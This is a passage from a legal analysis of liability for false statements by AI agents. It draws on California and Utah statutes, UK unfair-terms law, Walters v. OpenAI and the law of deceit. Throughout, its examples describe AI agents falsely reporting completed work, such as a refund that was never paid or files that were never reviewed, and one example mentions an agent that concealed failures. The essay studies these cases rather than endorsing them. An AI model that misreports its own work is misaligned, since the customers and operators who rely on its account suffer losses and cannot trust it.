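California and Utah have also passed laws against the excuse that the AI was responsible. California's law, which applies to private lawsuits in general, bars a defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A 2026 copy of the California Civil Code lists no amendment since.

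The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, including the developer, a software firm that adapted the model and the business that deployed the agent. It probably also covers an employee who gave a coding agent its task, so if a colleague sued her for passing on a false report, she could not argue in her defense that the agent had acted on its own. The law defines AI broadly, including systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. That clearly covers language models but may not cover a simple chatbot that matches keywords to prepared answers.

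Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right because the defendant keeps every other defense. The California Civil Code expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, and PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, a summary of the law, notes that parties can also present evidence about the fault of other people or companies. The furniture store could therefore blame the developer for training a model that makes false reports. The developer could blame the store for sending refund messages without checking its payment records, but neither could blame the model.

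The harder cases will be about foreseeability. A store that argues "the agent acted by itself" is making the banned argument, but one that argues "nobody could have expected the agent to write this" may be presenting permitted evidence. The two arguments can be nearly the same, and judges will have to distinguish them. The second is weak for false reports of completed work, because published error rates make such reports foreseeable.

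The customer still has to prove the rest of her claim. The California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) states the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on herself. AB 316 does not change this rule, so a store that had checked its payment records properly could still win without mentioning the agent's autonomy.

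### Utah's rule for generative AI

Utah's provision dates from a 2024 bill, *S.B. 149*, and the legislature amended it in 2026. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides that it is "not a defense" that generative AI "made the violative statement", carried out the illegal act or helped to bring about the violation. The rule applies to anyone accused of breaking a statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, such as the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act. It does not name developers or deployers.

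The definition of generative AI is narrower than California's. It covers only systems that are trained on data, are designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, and can produce unscripted output with little or no human oversight. A store's customer-service agent qualifies. A coding agent that works for a company's programmers probably does not, because it isn't designed to talk to consumers. Air Canada's chatbot may not have qualified either if it used prepared answers, though a business would have had trouble blaming a chatbot for text its own staff had written.

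The rest of the proof depends on which statute the business allegedly broke. A claim under the Consumer Sales Practices Act requires proof that a seller committed a deceptive act in connection with a consumer transaction. The Utah Code's *Deceptive act or practice by supplier* (2026) covers acts before, during or after the transaction, which includes a refund message sent weeks after the sale. The Act's examples of deceptive acts include a false statement about a customer's rights or remedies.

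An older version of that list, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, required the seller to have acted "knowingly or intentionally". Under that wording, a store could have accepted that it could not blame the AI but still argued that nobody at the store knew the refund message was false. The general list in force since May 6, 2026 no longer contains those words, although courts have yet to decide how it applies to an AI agent's false report.

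Under the Utah Code's *Actions by consumer* (2025), a customer misled by a store can sue for her actual losses and court costs. If the store proves that the violation was a genuine error that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent such errors, she can recover only the amount by which the violation unjustly enriched the store. The store would then probably have to pay a refund it had wrongly kept, but not her $35 overdraft fee.

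This exception makes carelessness relevant again but reverses the burden of proof, because the store has to produce evidence of its own precautions if it wants to limit what it pays. It would need to show a procedure that could reasonably be expected to stop false refund messages, most obviously a check for a payment before the message goes out. Showing only that the model made an unexpected mistake would not be enough.

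Telling customers that they are talking to an AI would not be enough to protect a business from liability for the AI's false statements. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI if a customer clearly asks, and the Utah Code protects businesses whose AI identifies itself at the start of a conversation and throughout it. But that protection covers only breaches of the disclosure rules, so a store whose agent identified itself as an AI and then falsely confirmed a refund could still be liable for the false confirmation.

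## Disclaimers addressed to the person who receives the report

Besides telling customers that they are talking to an AI, a business can warn them that the agent's messages may be wrong, or declare that it takes no responsibility for them. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, advise companies that use chatbots to give such warnings, including one that the chatbot's views are not the company's. Whether such a notice would defeat the refund customer's claim against the airline for the $155 she lost by believing the agent's message depends on which part of her claim the notice affects.

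### Reliance, responsibility and exclusion

If a notice makes it unreasonable for the customer to rely on a statement, her claim for negligent misrepresentation fails, even if the statement was false and the airline was careless. A court would consider what she knew when she acted, whether she had seen the notice, whether it covered the statement she believed, and whether she could have checked the statement. If the notice doesn't defeat the claim, it may still reduce her damages for contributory negligence. A&O Shearman cite the UKJT's example of a commercial user who ignores warnings supplied with an AI system.

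A notice can also show that the airline never assumed responsibility for the statement. English law normally requires an assumption of responsibility before it compensates pure economic loss. In the classic example, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favorable credit reference "without responsibility", and an advertising agency that relied on it lost money. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a careless statement could create liability for such a loss, but the bank won because of its disclaimer.

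A disclaimer of responsibility is less believable if the airline sends customers to the agent for refunds and lets it change their bookings. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed it. Even then, the provider may have implied something about how it developed or tested the tool. An airline that ran no tests could therefore face a claim over that implied statement instead of over the agent's output.

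Finally, an airline can use a notice to exclude liability that would otherwise exist, for example by writing "We are not liable for losses caused by our assistant." A court would ask whether the airline made the words part of the contract or otherwise brought them to the customer's attention, whether they cover carelessness, and whether a statute limits them. Air Canada's defense in *Moffatt* failed before any of these questions arose, because the airline never produced its tariff.

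Businesses sometimes word an exclusion of liability as something else, such as a statement about the customer's behavior. The sentence "You agree that you have not relied on our assistant" is there to stop the customer from suing, even though she may well have relied on it. Courts and legislators have had to decide how far such wording can avoid the limits on exclusions.

### Unfair-terms law in the UK

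Suppose first that a small company booked the ticket for one of its staff, and that the airline's chat window carries the notice "We are not liable for losses caused by our assistant." Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, the airline could exclude liability for negligence that causes financial loss only if it proved that the exclusion was reasonable. Knowing about the notice would not by itself mean that the company had accepted the risk. The Act also covers notices that deny a duty of care, so the airline could not avoid the reasonableness test by writing "we assume no responsibility" instead.

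Where the airline puts the exclusion affects what the court considers. The court judges a contract term by what the parties knew, or should have known, when they made the contract, but it judges a notice outside the contract by the circumstances when the liability arose. If the notice appears only in the chat window, the court can take into account that the agent had just confirmed a specific refund and that the company had no way to check it. If the airline capped its liability at a fixed sum instead of excluding it, the court would also have to consider the airline's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

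*Smith v Eric S Bush*, a 1989 House of Lords decision, shows how judges apply the test. A surveyor carelessly valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer relied on the valuation despite a disclaimer. The judges asked whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practically have gone elsewhere for advice, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear the loss. They found the disclaimer unreasonable. The airline would have a weaker case than the surveyor, because looking up whether it has made a payment is easier than valuing a house, and nobody else could have told the company about the refund.

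The customer in the main example is a consumer, so her protection comes from the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*. An unfair notice does not bind her. A notice is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to her detriment. The court again considers all the circumstances that existed when the rights in question arose. She does not accept a risk merely by knowing about a notice, and the court reads any ambiguity in its wording in her favour. The airline must also write the notice in plain language.

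For careless statements, the 2015 Act's absolute ban on excluding liability covers only death and personal injury, so it does not help a customer who lost money. But an airline that makes its agent the normal way to get a refund, and then excludes liability for false confirmations, would have trouble showing good faith. The Act also requires a court with enough information to consider whether a contract term is fair, even if neither side raises the issue. This helps a customer without a lawyer, but the duty does not extend to separate notices. The airline could not avoid these rules by choosing foreign law if the contract had a close connection with the UK.

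Neither Act treats honest information as an exclusion of liability. An airline that tells a customer it has not yet issued her refund is describing the facts, not avoiding liability for misstating them. Companies can therefore protect themselves much more safely by making the agent's messages accurate than by adding a disclaimer to a false one.

### The American approach

The US has no national statute that tests every business notice for reasonableness, so a dispute is more likely to depend on whether the customer reasonably relied on the message. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a court might examine choices such as where the company put the chatbot, how prominently it displayed its brand, what account information the chatbot could read, and how hard it was to reach a human.

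The article contrasts two chatbots. One is on a public webpage and looks up office hours, while the other is inside a customer's account, addresses her by name and gives her a payment deadline. A general warning would protect the company less in the second case. The airline's agent resembles the second chatbot and can also change the airline customer's booking. An American court might therefore reach the same result as an English one, but by finding her reliance reasonable rather than striking out the notice.

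### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American decision on AI warnings favored the company that gave them. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, the chatbot first replied that it could not open the link he gave it. After further requests, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, a member of the foundation's board, established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was made up, and he never published it.

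Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and on May 19, 2025 Judge Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Goldman quotes much of her order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that any one of the order's three grounds would have been enough to defeat Walters's claim.

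The judge's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the summary's accusation without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. This mattered because, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant.

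According to an analysis by AEI, an American think tank, the judge relied on both the general warnings and ChatGPT's replies to Riehl in the same session. Those replies included statements that ChatGPT could not access the internet or the document, and that it had no information about the period when the foundation filed the suit. The decision is therefore weak evidence that a standard warning about mistakes would be enough on its own.

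The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would invent facts. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every error no matter how much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and warn users, so the warnings also helped OpenAI as evidence of its own conduct.

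The third ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, and the judge found no basis for presuming harm. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons, but notes that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing similar ones.

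### Why a refund claim is different

A defamation claim protects the reputation of the person a statement describes. A statement does not damage that reputation if its only reader does not believe it, so Riehl's doubts helped to defeat Walters's claim. The refund customer read the message herself, believed it and lost money because of it, so the airline cannot rely on another reader's doubts.

Riehl also had advantages that the customer lacks. He knew the foundation from the inside, had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and could investigate the accusation. She may never have seen an AI agent make a false report, and the payment record is in the airline's own system. The judge asked what was reasonable for someone in Riehl's position, so the same approach could favor a customer who knew much less.

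Like the Hangzhou chatbot, ChatGPT was a general assistant writing about other people's affairs, while the airline's agent was reporting on the airline's own payment. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT draws a similar distinction. It considers a model developer unlikely to be making statements to a chatbot's users, and focuses on the company that uses the chatbot to serve customers. The airline's agent also wrote nothing like ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the document.

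Walters lost on negligence partly because he could not identify what OpenAI should have done. The refund customer can say that the airline should have checked for a payment before confirming one, so a court could accept everything in the Georgia order and still rule in her favor.

English defamation law may also give weight to warnings. Enyo Law report the UKJT's view that a court deciding what a text means and whether it caused serious harm would consider, as part of the context, a clear notice that the text is AI-generated and may contain hallucinations. But this view about defamation does not settle a claim by someone who relied on the text.

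### Three notices on the refund message

The airline could try three notices. A line under the chat window might read, "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The conditions of use might state, "Our assistant cannot make commitments on the company's behalf." Or the agent's message might read, "I have requested your refund. It is not confirmed until you receive an email from us."

| Notice | Makes reliance unreasonable? | Denies responsibility? | Excludes liability? |
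|---|---|---|---|
| AI can make mistakes | Rarely, for a specific confirmation | No | No |
| The assistant cannot make commitments | Only for promises | Only for promises | No |
| Not confirmed until an email arrives | Yes, for the refund, until the email arrives | Partly, because the airline promises a later confirmation | No |

The general warning conflicts with the agent's specific claim. If the agent writes "We have refunded $686 to your card", the customer has to choose between that statement and a standard line that appears under every message. The line gives her no reason to doubt this message more than any other, and it tells her to check a claim that she has no way to verify.

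Taking the warning seriously would defeat the agent's purpose, which is to spare customers a call to the airline. In Advani's airline tests, about one confirmation in nine was false, assuming that every successful conversation ended with a confirmation. A cautious customer would have to call after every conversation, even though most confirmations would be true.

The warning could even hurt the airline, because it is evidence that the airline knew its agent made mistakes. A warning would be a stronger defense if the agent had misstated a policy or if the false report had come from a coding tool, because the reader can often check such reports.

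If the fare rules did not entitle the customer to a refund, the term about commitments would help the airline argue that the agent's message did not create a right to one. If she had seen the term, it would also weaken any argument that the message accepted her request to change flights. But her negligence claim is that the airline told her something false and she acted on it, which does not depend on a commitment. A receptionist with no power to sign contracts can still mislead a caller about whether the company has sent a payment.

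The Mondaq article makes this point about chatbots in general. Lack of authority may explain why the company's terms did not change, but it does not settle whether the customer reasonably relied on information from a channel the company chose. The airline's term is also hard to reconcile with its own practice. If the airline lets the agent change bookings every day, it would be treating those changes as binding only when that suits the airline. A court could well find that unfair to consumers.

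The email notice can work because it changes the agent's report to say only that a refund has been requested. A customer who has just read that nothing is confirmed would find it hard to justify spending the money. The notice is in the message itself, concerns the fact she cares about, and tells her how to find out what happened. It can also prevent the loss, whereas an exclusion only determines who bears it.

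The disclaimer has to address the false belief that caused the loss, though. A notice about the refund would help the airline against a claim for the $35 overdraft fee but not for the $120 price rise, which happened because the customer thought the agent had changed her flight. To cover both, the message would have to make clear that neither the change nor the refund was confirmed. It should also give her a phone number to call if no email arrives by a deadline, such as within an hour. If the email could take a week, the airline would need to hold the old price for her, because the fare might rise while she waited.

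The email must also come from the airline's records, not from the agent. If the agent can trigger it by declaring the job finished, the email will repeat the false report. The message must not contradict itself either. "Your refund has been paid. It is not confirmed until you receive an email" would leave her unsure whether she had been paid. If both readings were possible, a UK court would adopt the one most favorable to her.

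If the payment goes through in seconds, the airline would do better to have the agent wait for the result before writing anything. The email notice is most useful when the payment company takes hours to respond.

The same idea applies when a coding agent reviews files for an employee. She learns very little from the notice "This review may contain errors", but "I opened 41 of the 100 files" shows her what still needs checking. Neither notice protects a colleague to whom she repeats only "Every file has been checked", because he never sees the original report.

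### Whether people heed warnings

The law on warnings assumes that people read them and adjust, but research support for this is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) describes some earlier work in which disclaimers made people more cautious and reduced overreliance on AI, and other work in which they often had no effect on experienced users. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who see the same warning many times may stop noticing it, and that others may take it as a sign that the system is honest about its limits and trust it more.

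A general warning could lead people to reject true answers as well as false ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) suggests this risk, although its experiment did not test warnings. It tested how people use chatbots to search for information. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but trust helped them when that answer was right. A notice attached only to an unconfirmed refund carries less of this risk because it does not cast doubt on the agent's other messages.

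*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they examined skepticism, verification or reliance. The tasks in those studies included medical diagnosis, quiz questions and consulting work, where people could check an answer at least partly against what they already knew. The refund customer has no such knowledge, so a warning might make her skeptical but can't help her verify the refund. These results therefore probably overstate how well a general warning would protect her.

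If the airline wants to convince a court that its notice worked, it could show different notices to different customers and count how many call when no email arrives. This would be much better evidence than proof that the warning appeared on the screen.

### The case for and against disclaimers

Disclaimers have a respectable purpose. AI agents make mistakes, and a company that admits this treats its customers more honestly than one that stays silent. Disclaimers also let companies offer tools that they could not guarantee. The developer of a free assistant that answers questions about any subject cannot check every answer, but the assistant can help people who would never pay a professional. The judge in *Walters* raised a similar concern, objecting that strict liability could make it impossible to operate a language model at all.

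A company can also argue that customers pay less when it does not have to insure them against every error, but for refund messages the saving is small. The earlier estimate of $9,300 in losses over 10,000 conversations is 93 cents per conversation, or about 9 cents at a tenth of that error rate. Most customers would probably accept a slightly higher fare to avoid the occasional $155 loss.

The main objection to these disclaimers is that a deployer invites people to rely on its agent and then disclaims responsibility for what the agent says. Walters's lawyers made a version of this argument in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), comparing OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue but tells it anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to a general assistant, whose users can often check another source. It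 fits the airline better, because the airline gives the recipient an unchecked report about its own payments, and the recipient can't get that information from anyone else.

Courts should therefore give general warnings more weight when an agent answers open-ended questions than when it reports its own work. If a standard warning defeated the refund customer's claim, the airline could keep sending false confirmations without paying for the losses, and would have little financial reason to check its payment records first.

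## Whether the AI's state of mind matters

Some people would say the airline's agent lied when it told the customer it had refunded $686. Others would say it confabulated, a term psychologists use for patients who unknowingly fill gaps in their memory with invented details. Still others think a program has no beliefs, so it can neither lie nor make an honest mistake. Lawyers can usually avoid choosing among these descriptions by calling the message a misrepresentation, which means only a false statement of fact.

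State of mind still matters for the tort of deceit, which requires dishonesty. Deceit is also the claim a company has most reason to fear, because no disclaimer can protect it from liability for its own fraud.

### The irrelevance argument

The argument that the agent's state of mind is irrelevant has four steps:

1. The agent is not a legal person, so if anyone is to answer for the message, it has to be someone else's statement.
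2. The airline presented the agent as speaking for it, so the message is the airline's statement.
3. If a claim requires the speaker to have known or intended something, a court looks for that knowledge or intention in the speaker.
4. The speaker is the airline, so it makes no difference whether the agent lied, confabulated or had no beliefs.

The second step depends on attribution and will usually succeed for an agent on a company's own service page. The third step is harder. A company has no mind either, so courts use the minds of the people who act for it. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan argues that AI agents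 reverse this arrangement, because they act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in a position of responsibility. A court that follows the third step may therefore find no state of mind at the airline.

### Claims that need no guilty mind

The AI's state of mind doesn't matter for most claims. If the fare rules entitled the customer to $686, the airline owes it under the contract whatever anyone thought. If she argues that the agent's message accepted her request to change flights, a court would ask how a reasonable customer would have understood the message. Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that contract law has always measured intention by what a party appeared to mean, not by what it privately meant. The customer's own state of mind could matter, unlike the agent's, because she couldn't hold the airline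 to a confirmation that she knew was a mistake.

Consumer law gives the same result. As *UPC* shows, a business can break the rules without meaning to mislead anyone. Intention can increase a fine, but the regulator would consider the intentions of the company's managers, not the AI's.

Negligence involves a judgment about fault, but in the UKJT's view a court would look for that fault in what people did. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, reach a similar result by applying two ideas from American law to AI agents. An employer can be liable for negligent selection if it hires someone without reasonable checks, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor them. Gabison and Xian think the human's fault is more likely to lie in supervision when an agent passes part of its work to other agents it has chosen, since the human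 didn't choose those agents.

Two airlines could test their agents equally well and use the same safeguards, and both agents could still send a message falsely saying that a refund had been paid. A perfect tool for reading a model's internal states, if one existed, might show that the first agent represented the refund as unpaid, while the second had no representation of the refund at all. It would be strange to hold only one airline negligent, because the staff of both did exactly the same things. A court would be judging what the airline knew about its agent rather than what the agent knew, so the result would change only if the first airline had already learned that its agent concealed failures. It would then have been careless to keep relying on the agent's own account of its work.

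### Why deceit is different

The modern English law of deceit comes from the House of Lords' 1889 decision in *Derry v Peek*. A tramway company had permission to run its trams with horses, but needed the Board of Trade's consent to use steam. The directors issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused its consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Peek sued the directors for deceit and lost, because they had honestly believed the prospectus. The judges accepted that carelessness could be evidence of fraud, but held that a careless statement is not fraudulent if its maker honestly believes it.

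In the leading speech in *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell set out the three states of mind that still define deceit: the defendant made the false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly.

The UKJT applies this rule to chatbots, although its statement is mainly about people who did not set out to cause harm. Enyo Law quote its conclusion that deceit requires that the developer or user either intended the AI to produce the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. According to Slaughter and May, a person who was not reckless must have had sufficient knowledge of the "parameters" of the statement. A&O Shearman add that nobody needs to have reviewed the particular message, as long as people were sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment. *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (Morgan, 2026) mentions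 only intention, but Enyo Law's version, which includes recklessness, is more likely to be right because it quotes the UKJT and matches *Derry v Peek*.

Some cases of deceit by AI would therefore be easy to decide. Suppose the airline's head of customer service instructs the agent to tell everyone who complains that their refund has been paid. He has never read a message to the customer in the main example, but he knows what kind of message she will get, knows such messages will often be false, and wants her to believe it. The airline would be liable for fraud.

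Usually, nobody has given such an instruction. The airline's managers wanted the agent to report accurately, and no employee saw this message before the customer did, so nobody at the airline had any belief about it.

It is hard to see how people could be dishonest about a sentence they did not know existed. A lawyer for the customer might still argue fraud from Lord Herschell's second category, a statement made "without belief in its truth", because he reasoned that only an honest belief prevents a false statement from being fraudulent. The airline had no belief in the truth of its message, so on a literal reading it committed fraud. But Lord Herschell was discussing directors who knew what their prospectus said, and he insisted on proof of fraud and "nothing short of that". The literal reading would also make every false message from an automated system fraudulent, including one that followed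 a payment company's mistaken confirmation.

Suppose an airline clerk wants to close a customer's case before his shift ends, so he writes "We have refunded $686 to your card", knowing he hasn't. He has committed fraud, and the airline is vicariously liable for it even if its managers are honest. If an AI agent writes the same sentence and the managers are just as honest, the customer suffers the same loss, but possibly nobody has defrauded her, because no human clerk knowingly lied.

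She also cannot prove dishonesty by combining what several honest people knew. In *Armstrong v Strain*, an English case from the early 1950s, the owner of a bungalow knew of its structural problems, but the estate agent who praised it to the buyer did not. The owner had not asked the agent to say anything false, and the buyer's fraud claim failed against both of them. The airline's accounts staff may likewise know that no refund went out, but if they don't know about the message, their knowledge does not make it a lie.

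The irrelevance argument still holds in one sense, because even a proven lie by the agent would not give the customer a claim in deceit. The agent isn't the speaker, and nobody is vicariously liable for it. But the argument's supporters usually present it as a way to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their software. In deceit it has the opposite effect, because a company that replaces its clerks with agents no longer has to answer for dishonest clerks.

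### What a finding of fraud changes

The customer may wonder why she should care, since she can sue for negligence instead. English law treats the two claims differently in several ways:

| | Negligent misrepresentation | Deceit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss she can recover | Foreseeable loss within the scope of the airline's duty | All loss that flows directly from the fraud, foreseeable or not |
| Her own carelessness | Can reduce her damages | Does not reduce them |
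| A term excluding liability | Can work if it passes the statutory tests | Does not protect a party from its own fraud |
| Punitive damages | Very unlikely | Possible, but only in narrow circumstances |

For the airline customer, the differences matter little. If the false report counted as deceit, that would settle the doubt over her $35 overdraft fee, and the airline could not argue that she should have checked her booking online. In the US, punitive damages might make a small claim worth a lawyer's time, since most states allow them for fraud but not for ordinary carelessness. In California, the problem of finding a responsible human would return, because a company pays punitive damages for an employee's fraud only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, approved it, or knowingly disregarded the danger of employing that person.

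Whether anyone at the seller was dishonest can greatly affect how much a business recovers for a coding agent's false report. Suppose a business pays $2,400 a year for a coding tool under a contract that caps the seller's liability at one year's fees. The tool falsely reports that it has reviewed every file, the business releases the software, and a defect in an unread file costs it $200,000. In negligence or breach of contract, the business recovers at most $2,400 if the cap is valid. If the seller committed fraud, the cap doesn't apply, and the business could recover the full $200,000.

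Defendants can fairly reply that these remedies are severe because fraud is a serious wrong. A company that made an honest mistake should not lose its contractual protection or pay punitive damages just because the mistake was a false statement. Any solution to the gap has to separate companies that deserve these remedies from those that don't.

### The programmer's knowledge

A court could look for the missing state of mind in the person who wrote the program. The main precedent is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades that were automated on both sides. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. A fault at the exchange cut off market price data, so B2C2's program fell back on a preset price and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. When Quoine noticed, it reversed the trades,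 and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. Since no human at B2C2 was watching when the trades took place, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. A majority of four judges ruled for B2C2, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* reports that the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had set out to exploit this.

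The trial judge, in a passage quoted by SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*, looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority in the Court of Appeal also counted what he knew from then until the contract was made, but not what he learned later. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) describes an email he sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The email proved only that he understood the problem once he had seen the trades.

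This test works well for conventional software. If the airline's programmer writes the message "Your refund has been paid" and makes it appear whenever a customer clicks a button, whether or not a payment follows, he knows that some customers will see a false message. A court could treat his knowledge as the airline's.

This approach works less well for a language model. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports that the majority relied on the fact that an algorithm is bound by the parameters its programmer set and will generally do only what it was programmed to do. The judges called such programs deterministic. An engineer can often turn off most of the randomness in a language model's output, but even then nobody could find the refund message by reading the code, because no one wrote the message or a rule for producing it.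 There is also no single programmer. The developer's staff trained the model without knowing about this airline, whose own staff wrote the instructions without knowing how the model would respond.

*Quoine* also concerned a different legal question, namely when one party's knowledge of another's mistake undoes a contract. Its most useful lesson for deceit is probably to consider what people at a company knew over a longer period. They can learn what their system does after they launch it, and what they know when it sends a message should count.

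### A deployer that knows and carries on

Recklessness is the most promising route within existing law. Suppose an airline's refund tool breaks on Monday, and the agent keeps telling customers that it has refunded them. On Tuesday, the head of customer service learns that every refund has failed, but he leaves the agent running until Friday because the phone lines are already busy. A customer who gets a refund message on Wednesday has a strong claim in deceit, because the head of customer service knew that any such message would almost certainly be false and wanted customers to believe it so that they wouldn't call.

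A general error rate is a harder case. On Advani's figures for airline conversations, roughly one confirmation in nine would be false. A manager who has read those figures knows that some of the agent's confirmations will be false but thinks any particular one is probably true. Negligence law would handle this easily, but deceit depends on whether he cared if the confirmations were true. If he ordered a check against the payment records and it was badly designed, he was careless. If he worked out that the check would cost more than the complaints and decided to let customers go on believing the messages, he looks much more like someone who doesn't care whether they are true. Many managers would fall between these two because they noticed the problem and meant to fix it but were busy with other work. A court would probably find most of them negligent but not fraudulent.

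A recklessness test separates companies in roughly the right way, because it reserves the severe remedies for those that knew about the false reports and chose to profit from them. But recklessness is hard to prove. English judges want strong evidence before they call someone dishonest, and lawyers may not allege fraud without credible material to support it. The customer will rarely have such material when her claim begins, because the airline holds the complaints and internal emails.

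A large company may also divide the knowledge between departments. If the complaints team knows about the false messages but the team that runs the agent does not, *Armstrong v Strain* could help the company even though the first team had all the information the second needed. Managers might even prefer not to find out. Courts can treat someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it, but this rule does not cover a manager who never suspected anything.

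A customer can sometimes sue over a human's statement instead of the agent's message. Suppose the airline's marketing director writes in an advertisement "Our assistant confirms your refund the moment it is paid" after seeing test results that contradict this. She has made a statement she knew was false, and a customer who relied on it can sue for deceit in the ordinary way.

### Objective standards in place of intent

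Ayres and Balkin would adopt a standard of liability that does not depend on the AI's intentions. They start from the premise that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do, so if liability depended on intention, people could escape it by using AI. They argue that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

They borrow two techniques from existing law. A court can ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what they thought. For example, it can treat a person who knew that harm was substantially certain as having intended it. A court can also ignore intention and compare a person's conduct with an external standard, as in negligence. For AI, they propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only if they acted with recklessness, knowledge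 or purpose, they would instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the law considers subjective states of mind in order to protect people's liberty. American law makes public figures such as Walters prove actual malice in a defamation claim so that fear of lawsuits won't keep people out of public debate. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado*, when it held that the state must prove that someone prosecuted for threats understood their threatening character. A program has no liberty to protect and isn't frightened of anything, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of these rules.

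They apply the proposal to defamation and copyright, not to deceit. Under US copyright law, a willful infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work. Since a language model can't infringe willfully, they would ask whether people acted reasonably when they designed and used it. For a defamatory answer, they compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter dangerous output and respond to new problems. Giving a warning would not excuse them from doing this.

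For a false refund message, their second technique would require the airline to act reasonably, but the customer already has that protection under the law of negligent misrepresentation. The proposal would add something only if a careless airline also faced the remedies for fraud, which is very close to what *Derry v Peek* rejected. The Court of Appeal had ruled for Peek because the directors had no reasonable grounds for their belief, and the House of Lords reversed. A legislature could decide that the old rule should not apply to AI, but it would need a reason to treat a careless company that uses an agent more harshly than a careless company that prints a prospectus.

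The liberty argument is also weaker here. The law of deceit requires dishonesty partly to protect free speech and partly because a finding of fraud damages a defendant's reputation and removes its contractual protection. Those consequences fall on the company and its staff, who can fear lawsuits even if the agent can't, and who might withdraw a useful service.

Ascribing intention to the program comes closer to filling the gap but doesn't establish knowledge. It is foreseeable that a customer will believe a refund message, so a court could presume that the agent intended her to believe it. To find that the agent knew the message was false, the court would need a further presumption, perhaps that an agent knows whatever its log contains. An agent whose log showed a failed payment would then "know" that the refund had failed, while one that had received a mistaken confirmation would not. This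 rule would be workable and would distinguish the two cases as most people would want. It would still make the airline liable for fraud when all of its staff were honest, just as it is already liable when a clerk lies. Whether that is fair depends on whether one thinks vicarious liability for a clerk's fraud rests on his wrongdoing or on the employer's decision to have him deal with customers.

### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

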